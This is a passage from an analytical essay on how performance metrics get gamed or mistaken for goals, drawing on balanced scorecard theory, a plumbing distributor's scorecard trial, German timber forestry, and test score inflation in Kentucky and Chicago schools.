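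Budde uses these ideas to define "balanced" precisely. A set of measures is balanced if no change in what the employee does can move one measure while leaving the goal and all the other measures unchanged. Budde proves that if the scorecard is balanced and the employee doesn't mind risk, some set of weights on the measures reproduces the goal exactly. If a measure can never move alone, its sensitivities must be a weighted sum of d and the other measures' sensitivities, and rearranging that equation gives d as a weighted sum of the measures' sensitivities.

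The rearrangement divides by the weight on d, which must not be zero. That requirement can cause problems, though Budde treats it as harmless. A shop might have two customer surveys, both of which respond only to staff begging for high marks. Neither score can move without the other, so the pair counts as balanced, yet no weights on them would reward anything the owner wants. The proof works under an added condition that Budde calls minimality, which rules out any measure whose sensitivities the employer could derive from the others. The exception matters in practice because an employer who adds a measure to prevent gaming of another gains nothing if the same trick raises both.

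Under both conditions every measure gets a weight other than zero, so the employer can't drop any of them without losing something.

Kaplan and Norton feared that paying by a weighted sum would give large bonuses to managers who did very well on a few objectives and badly on the rest, so they proposed paying bonuses only to managers who passed a threshold on every critical measure. Budde finds no theoretical support for this fear as long as the scorecard is balanced and the weights are right. However, his V is a simple sum, whereas Kaplan describes how companies create value as "multiplicative, not additive". In Kaplan's example, a new sales strategy may need training, databases and a new pay scheme, and may fail if any of these is missing. An extra day of training is then worth a lot or nothing, depending on whether the database works, so weights that are right this year may be wrong the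 next.

### A shop assistant and a survey

Suppose a shop assistant has three tasks: restocking the shelves, cleaning, and being courteous to customers. A unit of any task is worth 1, so the ideal is one unit of each, which requires effort valued at 1.5 and produces a joint gain of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

If the owner can measure only restocking, and does so without noise, the best weight is 1. The assistant does one unit of restocking and nothing else. The joint gain is 1 − ½ = 0.5, and congruity is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. Adding a noiseless measure of cleaning raises congruity to 2/3, and adding one of courtesy as well raises it to 1.

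Here, working on one task does not make the others harder, so a task that the owner leaves out goes unrewarded but loses no effort to the others, unlike the packer's care in the earlier example. This example therefore tests only whether added measures can cover the whole goal.

The argument for absorption no longer fully holds if the only available measure of courtesy is a customer survey, and pleading with customers for top marks raises the score as much as being courteous does. Pleading tires the assistant just as courtesy does, but it is worth nothing to the owner. Thiele (2007), in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, notes that Feltham and Xie call such activities "window dressing".

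With a weight of s on the survey, the assistant does s units of courtesy and s units of pleading, so the survey adds s − ½s² − ½s² = s − s² to the joint gain. This addition is zero at a weight of 1 and largest at a weight of ½, where it adds 0.25 to the 1 that the other two tasks produce. The survey is therefore still worth having at the best weight, and congruity is then 1.25/1.5, or 5/6.

The table shows what happens when pleading is more or less effective. The other two measures are clean and have a weight of 1 throughout.

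| Effect of pleading on the survey, relative to courtesy | Best weight | Congruity at the best weight | Weight at which the survey adds nothing | Joint gain at a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Double | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

Even in the bottom row, giving the survey a small weight is better than leaving it out. The same is true of any proxy that responds at all to the aspect it stands for, provided the owner weights it correctly. The weight doesn't have to be exact, since adding the survey does harm only if its weight is more than twice the best one.

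The owner has to choose the survey's weight before seeing any pleading. While the survey doesn't affect bonuses, nobody has a reason to plead, so the scores accurately reflect which assistants are naturally more courteous. An owner who studied those records would conclude that the survey is an accurate measure and give it a weight of 1. If pleading turns out to be as effective as courtesy at raising scores, that weight cancels the survey's benefit. If pleading is twice as effective, the result is worse than paying no bonuses at all.

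An owner could protect against this by starting with a small weight and sending in undercover shoppers whose reports don't affect anyone's pay. Someone who believes in absorption would also suggest measuring the pleading. If recordings from the till reveal every plea, the owner can keep a weight of 1 on the survey and put a weight of −1 on pleas. Courtesy then earns 1, pleading earns 1 − 1 = 0, and congruity is back to 1. That works until an assistant starts pleading in the car park, where the till doesn't record it. The owner then needs another measure, and will need one more each time the staff find a new way to raise the score.

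### What the employer has to know

Budde leaves out the employee's dislike of risk, which makes noise more expensive. In the notation of the previous section, where r is the dislike of risk and σ² the variance of the noise, the best weight on the survey is

1 / (1 + k² + r × σ²),

where k is the effect of pleading relative to courtesy. Noise and gaming reduce the weight in the same way, so a very noisy survey can be worth as little as one that is easy to game. But an owner can reduce noise by asking more customers, and that has no effect on k.

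The owner also has to know d, the value of each task. In the example every task was worth exactly 1, but the owner of a real business isn't given these values. If the measures are clean, rough guesses are good enough. A weight on courtesy that is 50% too low or too high still achieves three-quarters of the possible gain. The losses stay moderate because extra effort gets steadily more tiring, a limit that may not apply when a machine optimises for a target with slightly wrong weights. Many companies don't even have rough guesses. In a 2003 article that Martin summarises, Ittner and Larcker found that few companies had realised the potential benefits of non-financial measures, because they failed to identify, analyse and act on the right ones.

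Adding measures also raises an employer's costs. Thiele models an employer who can either buy better measures directly or hire a supervisor to collect them. The supervisor may not work hard at this, so the employer has to motivate the supervisor as well as the worker. Thiele finds that hiring a supervisor is worthwhile only if the supervisor can measure performance efficiently enough to outweigh this problem.

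Where tasks do compete for the same hours, a new measure can take effort from the tasks already measured. In the early 1990s, the business school at the University of Rochester changed how it evaluated and rewarded its faculty to improve teaching. According to Thiele, teaching improved significantly while research output declined. The school may well have been happy with that exchange.

Some measures cannot be enforced in a contract even if both sides trust them. Accounting rules govern profit figures, so an employee who has earned a bonus on profits can prove it in court, but no such rules govern surveys of customers or staff. Budde shows that if even one measure on a minimal, balanced scorecard is unenforceable, no formula based on the rest can reproduce the goal.

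Balance is the hardest condition to check. To know that no measure can move alone, the employer would have to know every aspect of the goal and everything that might move the measure, including tricks no employee has tried yet. Hubbard's argument starts with something people already care about and can name, so it gives an employer no way to notice what is missing from the list. At Analog Devices, the omission became obvious only after the share price had collapsed.

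### Seventeen measures in a plumbing business

Griffith and Neely (2008), in *Incentives and Managerial Experience in Multi-Task Teams*, studied a company that came close to testing a scorecard properly. The company, a multinational distributor of heating and plumbing products, had been paying its British branches a bonus based on their profits. Senior managers worried that the branches were competing with each other for customers and neglecting things that would benefit the business later, such as customer loyalty and supplier relations. From August 2002 to July 2004, one division replaced the profit bonus with a scorecard, while another kept the profit bonus.

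The scorecard had 17 financial and non-financial measures. Each month, a branch got a green, amber or red grade on each measure, which earned every employee 3, 1.5 or 0 points. A point was worth £1 to ordinary staff, so they could earn at most £612 a year, about 5% of a typical salary. The bonuses cost about the same in total as before, so the comparison is between two kinds of bonus rather than between a bonus and none.

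Griffith and Neely matched each branch with the nearest one from the other division, on average 4.5 kilometres away, and adjusted for the weather and for demand from the building trade. Monthly sales rose by £4,538 more per branch in the division with the scorecard. Trading profits did not rise, and later fell somewhat relative to the other division, because costs grew at least as much as sales. Most of the extra cost was for transport and labour.

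The weights may explain this result. Profit already combines sales and costs in the right proportions, at least in the short run, whereas the scorecard paid the same for a green grade on any of the 17 measures, whatever it was worth to the company. The firm hoped for long-run gains, but the difference in profits between the divisions did not change in the year of data after the scheme ended.

Some of the measures were also poor. Only 32% of employees answered one round of the staff satisfaction survey, but the firm used the results anyway. In interviews, branch managers complained about wrong figures and about being judged on things they couldn't control, such as collecting debts from customers who had no money.

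The results for individual branches are more favorable to the scorecard. Branches that scored well on the non-financial measures tended to be more profitable (a correlation of 0.66), even among those that had previously done badly. The firm may have found real drivers of profit, or capable managers may simply do well on every measure. The scheme also worked better in branches with experienced managers. Griffith and Neely suggest that experience matters because a scorecard leaves so much for the manager to work out. For example, it might show that a branch kept 5% fewer customers than last year, but not who left or why.

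The firm did not choose the division at random. Its managing director was keen on new management methods, especially the scorecard, which could have affected the results in other ways. Still, comparing neighbouring branches of one firm is much more informative than comparing firms that chose to adopt a scorecard with firms that didn't.

Studies comparing firms have had mixed results. Ittner, Larcker and Randall (2003), in *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms*, found that firms using a broader set of measures than similar firms had higher stock market returns and were more satisfied with their measurement systems. Using the balanced scorecard process itself was associated with greater satisfaction but had almost no association with economic performance. Measuring broadly may therefore help, although successful firms can also afford to measure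 more. In a review of the research, Albertsen and Lueg (2014) concluded that the scorecard's relevance "remains unproven".

### Leaving the weights to a supervisor

To avoid the difficulties with formulas, Kaplan and Norton proposed that superiors discuss the results with each manager and then use their judgement to set the bonus. In theory, the bonus could then reflect parts of the manager's work that can't be written into a contract. But the superior can always refuse to pay afterwards, so managers can believe the promise of a bonus only if breaking it would cost the company more than it saved.

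Budde gives an example in which an employee has two equally valuable activities, and the only enforceable measure responds twice as strongly to one as to the other. With the best weight on that measure, the employee does 1.2 units of the first activity and 0.6 of the second, instead of 1 of each. Congruity is 0.9. If the company replaced this formula with a bonus based purely on judgement, the bonus would have to be at least 1 to cover the full cost of the employee's effort. By refusing to pay, the company would save 1 but lose 0.1 in every later period, because it would have to go back to the formula. The employee can therefore trust the company to pay only if the company discounts the future by less than 10% per period.

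The promise is much easier to keep if the company also pays by formula and uses judgement only for what the formula misses. The bonus then needs to be just 0.1. Refusing to pay it saves 0.1 once and loses 0.1 in every later period, so the employee can trust the company at any discount rate up to 100%. Budde concludes that companies should use subjective rewards to fill the gap left by the formula, and that better formal measures make this easier because they shrink the gap.

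This assumes that the superior sees exactly what the employee contributed and wants to reward it. According to Martin's summary of a study by Ittner, Larcker and Meyer, a large bank that researchers call Global Financial Services let supervisors decide how much each scorecard measure should count towards bonuses. Supervisors ignored some measures, considered things that weren't on the scorecard, and changed their criteria from one period to the next. They gave most weight to financial results. Among the non-financial measures, they did not favour those that best predicted future financial results. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

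In terms of Budde's equation, the bank's supervisors were choosing the weights and setting some to zero. Reporting a measure does not protect the goal it tracks if the measure has no weight.

Evaluators sometimes do this even when they have no favourites to protect. In an experiment by Lipe and Salterio, in *The Balanced Scorecard*, business students evaluated the managers of two divisions of a clothing company. Each division had its own strategy, and its scorecard combined measures shared by both divisions with measures unique to it. As Taylor (2004) describes the results, the 58 students gave better evaluations when the shared measures were good, but good results on the unique measures had no similar effect. Shared measures are easier to compare, and in real companies they are mostly financial. A division adds unique measures to capture what is special about its own work, so neglecting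 them would undo much of the benefit of adding them.

Later experiments suggest that evaluators don't inevitably favor shared measures. Banker, Chang and Pizzini, in a follow-up also called *The Balanced Scorecard*, found the same preference, but it reversed when they told evaluators how the measures were linked to each division's strategy. Those evaluators relied more on the linked measures. Gagne, Hollister and Tully, in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, found that people used both shared measures and those unique to a division. But explanations don't always help. Newswise reported on two experiments by Lasse Mertins and two colleagues, with about 240 people in all. In one, participants ignored information about the chief executive's emphasis on social responsibility, regarded the measures of it as less relevant, and gave more weight to financial performance.

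### Making a target harder to game

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, accepts much of the case for absorption. Even an obviously biased measure of a neglected part of the goal can help. But people can game each new metric in its own ways, which somebody has to find and block. Adding metrics may achieve little if people can exploit all of them in the same way, as with the two surveys whose scores only begging can raise. Manheim therefore recommends imagining how people will game a metric before introducing it. The shop owner could have done this by asking a few assistants how they would get top marks.

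Some of Manheim's other suggestions work by hiding the target. If employees understand the goal but don't know which evidence of it the employer will check, their best plan may be to pursue the goal itself. The employer would then get the benefit of a complete scorecard while measuring only a few things. But people work out a secret metric by watching who gets rewarded, and managers who are themselves judged on the results may leak it. Secrecy works best for a metric that the employer uses once and then replaces.

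The employer can also decide after the work is done which measures to count, and throw out any that someone has clearly gamed. This makes gaming risky, but it gives the employer the kind of discretion that led to complaints at Global Financial Services. Manheim suggests publishing the procedure in advance and having someone with no stake in the outcome make the choice.

A lottery removes that discretion. The company announces all the possible measures and draws their weights at random at the end of the year. In Budde's model, random weights alone would make no difference, since an employee who doesn't mind risk responds to the average weight. The lottery may instead reduce the cost of measuring. An owner who can check only one aspect in five can choose it at random and multiply the reward by five, which gives the staff the same average incentive as checking everything. But pay then depends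 on luck, which Manheim warns people may find unfair.

Another option is to reduce the pressure to optimise the metric. A company can pay a bonus for reaching a satisfactory level and nothing for going beyond it, so that salespeople have less reason to harass customers or steal each other's credit. But people may then stop trying once they reach the threshold, and a limit can also become a target. Manheim cites rules on how many hours airline crews may work. Airlines now try to schedule crews as close to the maximum as possible, and the crews may be more overworked than before anyone counted their hours.

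If none of this is good enough, Manheim suggests using the measures for feedback instead of rewards. A company could use its performance figures to find out who is excelling and who is struggling, and ask the first group to mentor the second. This is close to Kaplan's cockpit analogy, in which the pilot reads many dials but isn't paid according to the readings.

### Mistaking the measure for the goal

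A measure can affect people's behaviour even if it has no effect on their pay. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler use the word *surrogation* for the tendency to lose sight of what a measure stands for and treat the measure as the thing itself. A manager who has to improve customer satisfaction may come to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. Surrogation differs from gaming because someone who games a score knows that it isn't the goal.

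In their experiments, managers made choices that maximised the measure even when these worked against the strategy. Paying them for the measure strengthened this tendency, but it persisted when the researchers removed the payment, and even when they changed the payments so that maximising the measure cost the managers money. A later study by Tayler and others found surrogation among managers who merely received a measure and knew it mattered no more for their pay than any other.

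These results partly support the case for absorption. When Choi, Hecht and Tayler paid people for several measures of a strategy instead of one, payment increased surrogation by less. With several imperfect measures of the same thing, people probably find it easier to remember that none of them is the thing itself, so a scorecard may be useful even if its weights are wrong. But people tend to surrogate even without payment, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use measures purely as information.

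Some other remedies don't involve adding measures. Managers were less prone to surrogation, or confusing the measure with the goal, when they had helped select the strategy, though taking part in the discussion alone did not seem to have the same effect. Jeremiah Bentley, an accounting researcher, found that people who were allowed to explain their decisions in writing were less likely to surrogate and distorted their decisions less to suit the measure.

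## German forests managed for timber yield

When an owner rearranges a forest to suit a number, the forest can lose whatever the number leaves out, even though trees can't respond to rewards as the workers and branch managers did. The best-known account of this is *Seeing Like a State*, by the political scientist James C. Scott. The book presents German forestry as a parable about how states simplify what they govern, but foresters' own measurements support only part of the story.

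### From counting trees to planting them

Scientific forestry developed in Prussia and Saxony from about 1765. Before then, officials divided a forest into as many plots as its trees took years to grow, and cut one plot a year. Maps were poor and the best trees were unevenly spread, so equal plots gave unequal amounts of wood and revenue was hard to plan. Wood was also running short. Scott says, "exaggerating only slightly", that the crown was interested in only one number for its forests, the revenue from the timber it could extract each year.

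Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt at a more precise count. His assistants walked side by side through a sample plot, carrying boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and tagged every tree with the matching nail. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so subtracting the leftover nails gave the number of trees of each size. Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained, checked the results against real trees, and drew up tables of growth by age. With these tables and a few field tests, a forester could estimate the timber in an entire forest.

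At this point, timber volume was only a metric. It became a target when foresters began to remake the forests to maximise it. They cleared the underbrush and dead wood and planted large areas with a single species, in straight rows and at the same time. They favoured Norway spruce, which is hardy, fast-growing and valuable. According to Scott, foresters first saw spruce as a way to revive overused mixed woods, but the first crop was so profitable that few went back to mixtures. *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century* (2022), a study of spruce forests in Saxony, adds practical reasons. Conifers were easier to plant on cleared land, while frost, compacted soil and browsing deer made it hard for young beeches to establish themselves.

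Inspectors began to judge a forest by its neatness, and a guard whose section looked untidy could get into trouble. This resembles surrogation, since the inspectors had begun to treat tidy rows as if they were good forestry.

Pretzsch (2005), in *Diversity and Productivity in Forests*, describes a widespread belief among foresters that a forest which produced timber sustainably would automatically provide its other benefits too. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, they assumed that the other benefits were complements to timber.

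### Harm that takes a generation to arrive

When the clock packer became careless, the count of packed clocks did not suffer. Nor did anyone in the forests have to shirk or cheat, since the timber was real and the foresters did what their employers wanted. The difference is that some of what they removed may have been sustaining the timber they counted. Scott's explanation amounts to a chain:

remove litter, dead wood and other species → less organic matter and soil life → poorer soil → slower growth in the next planting → less timber

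In Scott's account, the first spruce crop grew well partly because it was using up soil that the old forest had built. A *rotation*, the time from planting a stand to felling it, could last 80 years, so the people who planted the first crop would never see how the second turned out.

Suppose a mixed forest yields 100 units of timber every 80-year rotation. Spruce on the same rotation yields 150 units at first, but each crop makes the soil a quarter less productive for the next, so the second and third harvests yield 112.5 and 84. Spruce first yields less than the mixed forest at the third harvest, 240 years after the first planting. Even a forester who foresaw this might still have planted spruce, because at 3% interest a loss 80 years away counts for less than a tenth of the same loss today.

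Two aims can therefore be substitutes in the short run and complements in the long run. Leaving slow-growing beeches to improve the soil reduces the timber yield in this rotation but may increase it in later ones. If it does, neglect of the soil will eventually show up as lower yields, whereas the packer's neglect would never show up in the count.

### What happened to the second crop

Scott quotes a description of pure stands that grew excellently in the first generation and showed "an amazing retrogression" in the second, with a production loss of 20 to 30% over two or three generations of spruce. The worry goes back to 1923 reports from Saxony that significant areas of second- and third-rotation spruce were growing poorly, as Evans recounts in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*. People blamed insects, air pollution, monoculture and intensive forestry. Evans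 concludes that much of the trouble came from planting spruce on unsuitable sites.

Powers (1999), in *On the sustainable productivity of planted forests*, explains what went wrong on those sites. They were poorly drained lowlands with heavy clay soil, where the roots of the original hardwoods had left channels that carried water away. The channels gradually clogged under the spruce, and waterlogging then kept its roots close to the surface, where they dried out in a drought. This supports Scott's general point, since no timber table included old root channels, but it applies only to certain soils. On better-drained land, "spruce sickness" either did not occur or affected only places that earlier use had degraded. Powers also cites a 1975 review by Stone, who concluded that the declines were often "more mythical than real". Where foresters had kept detailed records, the second generation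 had generally grown better than the first.

Litter gathering, which people had practised for decades, was one cause of the real declines, and grazing had damaged the woods too. So some traditional uses of the forest had been harming the soil, and the timber count included neither those uses nor the soil's condition. Adding both to the target would have meant deciding how much of one to give up for the other.

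Scott also says that the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, entered German to describe the worst cases of decline in the simplified forests. But Reif (2014), in *Gemeinschaftsgut Wald*, attributes the forest dieback of the 1980s to acid pollution combined with years of extreme weather.

The clearest example of Scott's chain comes from South Australia, where foresters planted radiata pine on a large scale from about 1920, with rotations of roughly 35 years. In 1966 Andrew Keeves compared the first and second crops and found that the second was about 30% less productive on average. Foresters had been burning the debris after felling, which destroyed organic matter and let weeds in. Experiments showed that keeping the debris and controlling the weeds largely solved the problem. According to *Evidence of productivity changes*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, later crops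 grow substantially better than the first, partly because of better planting stock. The yield did depend on organic matter, but foresters could restore the organic matter without giving up monoculture.

An experiment in Louisiana comes closest to showing foresters raising one harvest at the expense of the next. Powers reports that working the soil with machines before planting increased the first crop of pine. Ten years into the second rotation, one species held 56% less wood than the first crop, and another held 38% less. The machines appeared to have left a hard layer underground. However, nobody repeated the soil treatment before the second planting, so part of the gap may be due to the loss of its benefits.

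Foresters rarely keep comparable records from one rotation to the next, so it is hard to know how common such declines are. FAO points out that most comparisons began because someone was already worried about yields, so the older literature probably overstates the problem.

### Growth since 1870

The best long-run evidence comes from experimental plots that German forestry researchers have measured since the 1870s. Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues analysed 36 spruce plots and 22 beech plots, all pure, even-aged stands, in *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (2014). Between 1960 and 2000, the growth of a stand of a given age rose by 10% for spruce and 30% for beech. Some of the records cover successive stands on the same ground, so the plots should have shown a decline if spruce generally ruined its own soil within two or three generations.

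These gains in growth are weaker evidence that monoculture is harmless. Over the same period, the climate warmed, the growing season lengthened, and the air became richer in carbon dioxide and nitrogen. All of these can speed up growth, so they may have hidden some damage to the soil. Growth also increased less on poor soils. The measured volume overstates the gain, because the wood became less dense (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2018, *Wood density reduced while wood volume growth accelerated in Central European forests*).

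The main limitation is that the researchers excluded plots hit by storms or bark beetles. Pretzsch's earlier comparison of pure and mixed stands has the same limitation, because foresters usually abandoned plots after severe damage. In undisturbed stands up to the age of 50, spruce and Douglas fir produce two to four times as much stem wood by weight as other commercial species. Mixing beech into spruce stands cut production to 70% of that of pure spruce on the sites that suited spruce best, and raised it to as much as 130% where beech thrived.

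Disturbances can change the result. In one mixed stand, the drought of 1976 slowed the growth of spruces much more than that of beeches. When spruces weaken or die, neighbouring beeches can use the space. In *Growth dynamics in a changing environment*, Spiecker reports that storms in 1990 blew down more than a year's allowable cut in the public forests of the Black Forest. More recently, drought and bark beetles have killed conifers across much of Germany. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022), which summarises Gabriel Popkin's reporting for Science, describes a huge dieback triggered by climate change and a fierce debate about German forestry. According to Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025), Germany's spruce stock fell by 17% between 2012 and 2022, and the spruce supply is likely to halve from 2050.

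The harm therefore shows in the timber figures, but it did not come about mainly in the way Scott describes. Drought and beetles caused much of it, worsened by a climate that nobody in 1800 could have predicted. The foresters' choice of spruce added to the damage, but it is hard to say how much without knowing how mixed forests would have fared on the same land.

### What other people and species lost

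The peasants were harmed before 80 years had passed. The old woods had given them grazing, firewood, food, medicines and raw materials, and Scott calls the single-species forest a disaster for them. They still had some use of the forest, because the authorities could not police such large areas and people went on grazing animals and taking wood. But they would have suffered the same losses even if every later spruce crop had outgrown the first.

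The old forests were about three-quarters broadleaf trees, so replacing them with conifers removed much of the habitat of other species. Foresters later put up nest boxes for birds that had lived in hollow trees, reintroduced spiders, and set up ant colonies. In *The Uses of Forest History*, the historian Uekötter calls the applied study of forest insects a "repair science" for the problems of monocultures.

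Some plantations become more diverse as they age. Powers cites a study in Washington state, where other species made up more than half of the living trees in Douglas fir plantations after 65 years. German foresters who kept clearing the undergrowth would have left other species much less chance to grow.

### Whether more measures would have helped

The table gives a rough assessment of what foresters could have added to the timber count around 1830.

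| Left out of the count | Did foresters know about it? | Could they have measured it? | When would the measure have shown harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grazing, firewood and food for villagers | Yes | Yes, by counting animals and loads | Within a year or two |
| Variety of tree species | Yes | Yes, with more colours of nail | As soon as they replaced the old trees |
| Losses to storms and insects | Yes | Yes, by recording fallen and dead trees | After some decades |
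| Soil fertility | Partly | Only crudely | After decades, or in the next crop |
| Fungi and other soil life | Barely | No | Unknown |

Officials could have measured the use in the first row by counting the villagers' cows, but the crown had little reason to reward forests for feeding them. The villagers valued their uses of the forest, but these were only marginally part of the target-setters' goal. A better proxy doesn't help people whose interests the target-setter doesn't share.

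The foresters disagreed about how mixing tree species affected a forest. In 1804 Georg Ludwig Hartig, a founder of forestry science, recommended converting mixed stands of conifers and broadleaf trees into pure ones as soon as possible because he feared that mixing reduced yield. In 1828 Heinrich Cotta called the preference for pure stands a harmful prejudice, arguing that mixed stands grew better and suffered less from insects and storms. Nobody had the data to settle this until the experimental plots had been running for decades. On many sites the results supported Hartig on growth, but they provided little evidence about storm and insect damage because damaged plots dropped out of the experiments.

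Soil health would have been the hardest goal to include in the measure. The argument that anything important leaves traces holds for soil, but someone has to know which traces to look for and what they mean. A forester in 1830 might reasonably have taken a deep layer of humus as a sign of healthy soil and rewarded it. But under spruce, a thick layer can mean that needles are rotting too slowly to return their nutrients to the soil, so rewarding deep humus would have favoured the wrong trees.

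About a hundred years ago, foresters in Saxony tried to protect the soil by planting small groups of beech among the spruce, 40 to 50 metres apart. *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century* reports that the humus is now thinner and more biologically active in and around these groups, up to about 40 metres from their centres. This fits what the foresters hoped for, but the researchers sampled humus around only four groups and didn't test whether the spruce grew any better.

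Foresters now measure more than Beckmann did, but timber is still a target. In the public forests of south-western Germany that Spiecker studied, ten-year plans set an allowable cut based on the expected sustainable yield. Foresters there also record every unplanned felling and its cause, such as storm, snow, drought or insects, which gives them a yearly check on losses that the planned cut doesn't show. The national inventory tracks the area and stock of each species, along with features such as dead wood, which earlier foresters cleared away. Recording dead wood doesn't by itself protect it. The inventory revealed the loss of spruce within a decade, but on an 80-year rotation the trees planted in its place won't be ready to fell until after 2100.

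## Schools judged by test scores

Holmström and Milgrom's leading example was teaching. Schools are a good place to look for neglect because pupils often sit several tests, only some of which have consequences. Researchers can compare the results instead of arranging secret inspections, as they had to in the Fujian factories.

Schools can neglect whole subjects, taking time from history or music because only reading and maths count. They can also neglect parts of a tested subject, because a test covers only some of what pupils are supposed to learn. *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of teachers who cut back eighth-grade maths to the portion on the test. Their pupils' scores may rise while learning in the rest of the subject stays the same or declines.

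Testing more subjects can reduce the neglect of whole subjects, but neglect of topics within a subject is harder to cure because no test can ask about everything. In Education Week (2008), the testing expert Daniel Koretz compares a test to a political poll, which questions a small sample of voters to learn about the whole electorate. A poll would stop working if the candidates knew whom the pollster would call. Similarly, teachers who can predict the questions can concentrate on them and drop other material. Koretz argues that this inflates scores even when everything on the test belongs in the curriculum.

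### How a second test reveals inflated scores

Suppose a maths course has ten topics, and the test that counts always covers the same four. A held-out test, which affects nobody's job or grades, covers all ten. At first, pupils have mastered half of each topic.

| What the school does | Mastery of the four tested topics | Mastery of the other six | Score on the test that counts | Score on the held-out test |
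|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Teaches everything better | 60% | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Adds lessons on the tested topics | 70% | 50% | 70 | 58 |
| Moves lessons to the tested topics | 70% | 40% | 70 | 52 |
| Coaches pupils in the format of the test | 50% | 50% | 70 | 50 |

Scores are *inflated* if they rise by more than pupils' knowledge of the whole subject. This happens in the last three rows, where scores rise by 20 points on the test that counts but by at most 8 on the held-out test. But pupils know less about the other six topics only when the school moves lessons away from them. So a gap between the two tests is evidence of inflation, but not necessarily of neglect. To detect neglect, researchers need separate results for the topics or subjects that don't count.

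In the United States, the usual held-out test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to a sample of pupils in each state. Each pupil answers only part of a large pool of questions, so NAEP can cover more of a subject than any one child could answer questions on. But this design can't produce the score for each pupil and school that rewards and penalties usually require.

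### Kentucky's reading scores

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a state test, KIRIS, to decide which schools would get cash rewards and which would come under state supervision. KIRIS measured skills similar to those in NAEP, so scores on the two tests should have moved roughly together. But Koretz pointed out that between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS while falling slightly on NAEP (Education Week, 2008).

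Kentucky's tests were broad, covering maths, reading, science, social studies and writing, and they included open-ended questions. Even so, a panel of testing experts told the legislature that the tests were "seriously flawed" and not reliable enough to decide which schools to reward or penalise (Harp, 1995). In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers credited the first gains in their own schools much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

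Kentucky's later results are more encouraging. Its average NAEP score in fourth-grade reading rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. But the share of pupils left out of the test, mainly because of disabilities, also rose, from 3.9% to 8.9%, according to a reanalysis by Lauress Wise. If the extra 5% would have scored 40 points below the others, including them would have lowered the average by 2 points, enough to make the gain statistically insignificant. The reanalysis estimated the missing pupils' scores using results from the state's own test, and the gain remained statistically significant, as Hoff (1999) reported in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*. So Kentucky's pupils probably did come to read better, but later than the state test first showed an improvement.

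The same comparison is now possible for the whole country. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimates, from results between 2009 and 2024, that state test scores rise by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. (A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread.) In the two-year periods since 2015, excluding the pandemic, state scores rose by about 0.03 standard deviations on average while NAEP scores fell by about 0.02, so anyone who looked only at the state tests would have thought that schools were improving.

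Part of that gap may reflect real progress in skills that states emphasise and NAEP does not, which Reardon and colleagues don't try to separate from inflation. They also find that the two kinds of test mostly show pupils improving in the same places. After allowing for errors in both, they estimate the correlation between the tests' two-year changes at between 0.74 and 0.83. State scores are therefore still useful for comparing states, even though they exaggerate progress.

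NAEP results are noisy. The test typically samples about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject, and the typical error in a state's two-year change is also about 0.05 standard deviations. One comparison in one state can reveal inflation as large as Kentucky's, but it can't distinguish an average amount of inflation from sampling error.

### Chicago's test and what it left out

Chicago's school district introduced two policies in 1996–97. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs if scores didn't improve. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score in reading and maths. Those who failed had to attend summer school, and those who failed again generally had to repeat the year. Both policies relied on a single multiple-choice exam, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills.

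*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) compared Chicago pupils' scores with those predicted from their backgrounds, their earlier results and the district's previous trend. It also compared Chicago with Midwestern cities that had no such policy, including Milwaukee and St. Louis. Scores in Chicago and the other cities moved together until 1996, when Chicago's began to pull ahead, by about 0.35 standard deviations in maths and 0.25 in reading. A maths gain of 0.3 standard deviations is about a quarter of the difference between one grade and the next. Low-scoring schools, which had the most to fear from the policy, improved the most.

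Pupils also took a state test with no direct consequences. Their scores on it kept rising, but after accounting for earlier trends and for other cities in Illinois, Jacob estimates that the policy had a slight negative effect on them. In the schools with the best results before the policy, scores on the state test dropped by about 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations.

The state test was an imperfect held-out test. It had more problem-solving and less plain computation than the high-stakes exam. Pupils may also have stopped trying on it once they knew it didn't count, which would have lowered their scores even if they had learned just as much. In *High Stakes in Chicago*, a summary for a general audience in Education Next, Jacob notes that scores on the two tests rose by roughly the same amount over the whole decade. The gains look inflated only when compared with earlier trends, and he thinks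 the data don't settle the matter. The published version of the study, Jacob (2005), limits its claim of no improvement on the state test to younger pupils.

From before the policy to 1998, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on maths questions about basic skills, such as computation, but by only 1.7 points on questions about estimation, interpreting data and solving problems. Pupils improved by nearly 5.7 points on computation with fractions, but little or not at all on word problems with several steps. Basic skills made up much of the exam and were probably easier to teach.

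In reading, pupils improved about equally on every type of question, but they improved more on questions later in the exam. After adjusting for difficulty, they gained 3.6 points on the first fifth of the exam and nearly 6.7 on the last fifth. Jacob takes this as a sign that pupils kept concentrating for longer. Longer concentration raises the score without any change in how well pupils read. Guessing would explain only 10 to 15% of the gains, even if every additional answer was a random guess.

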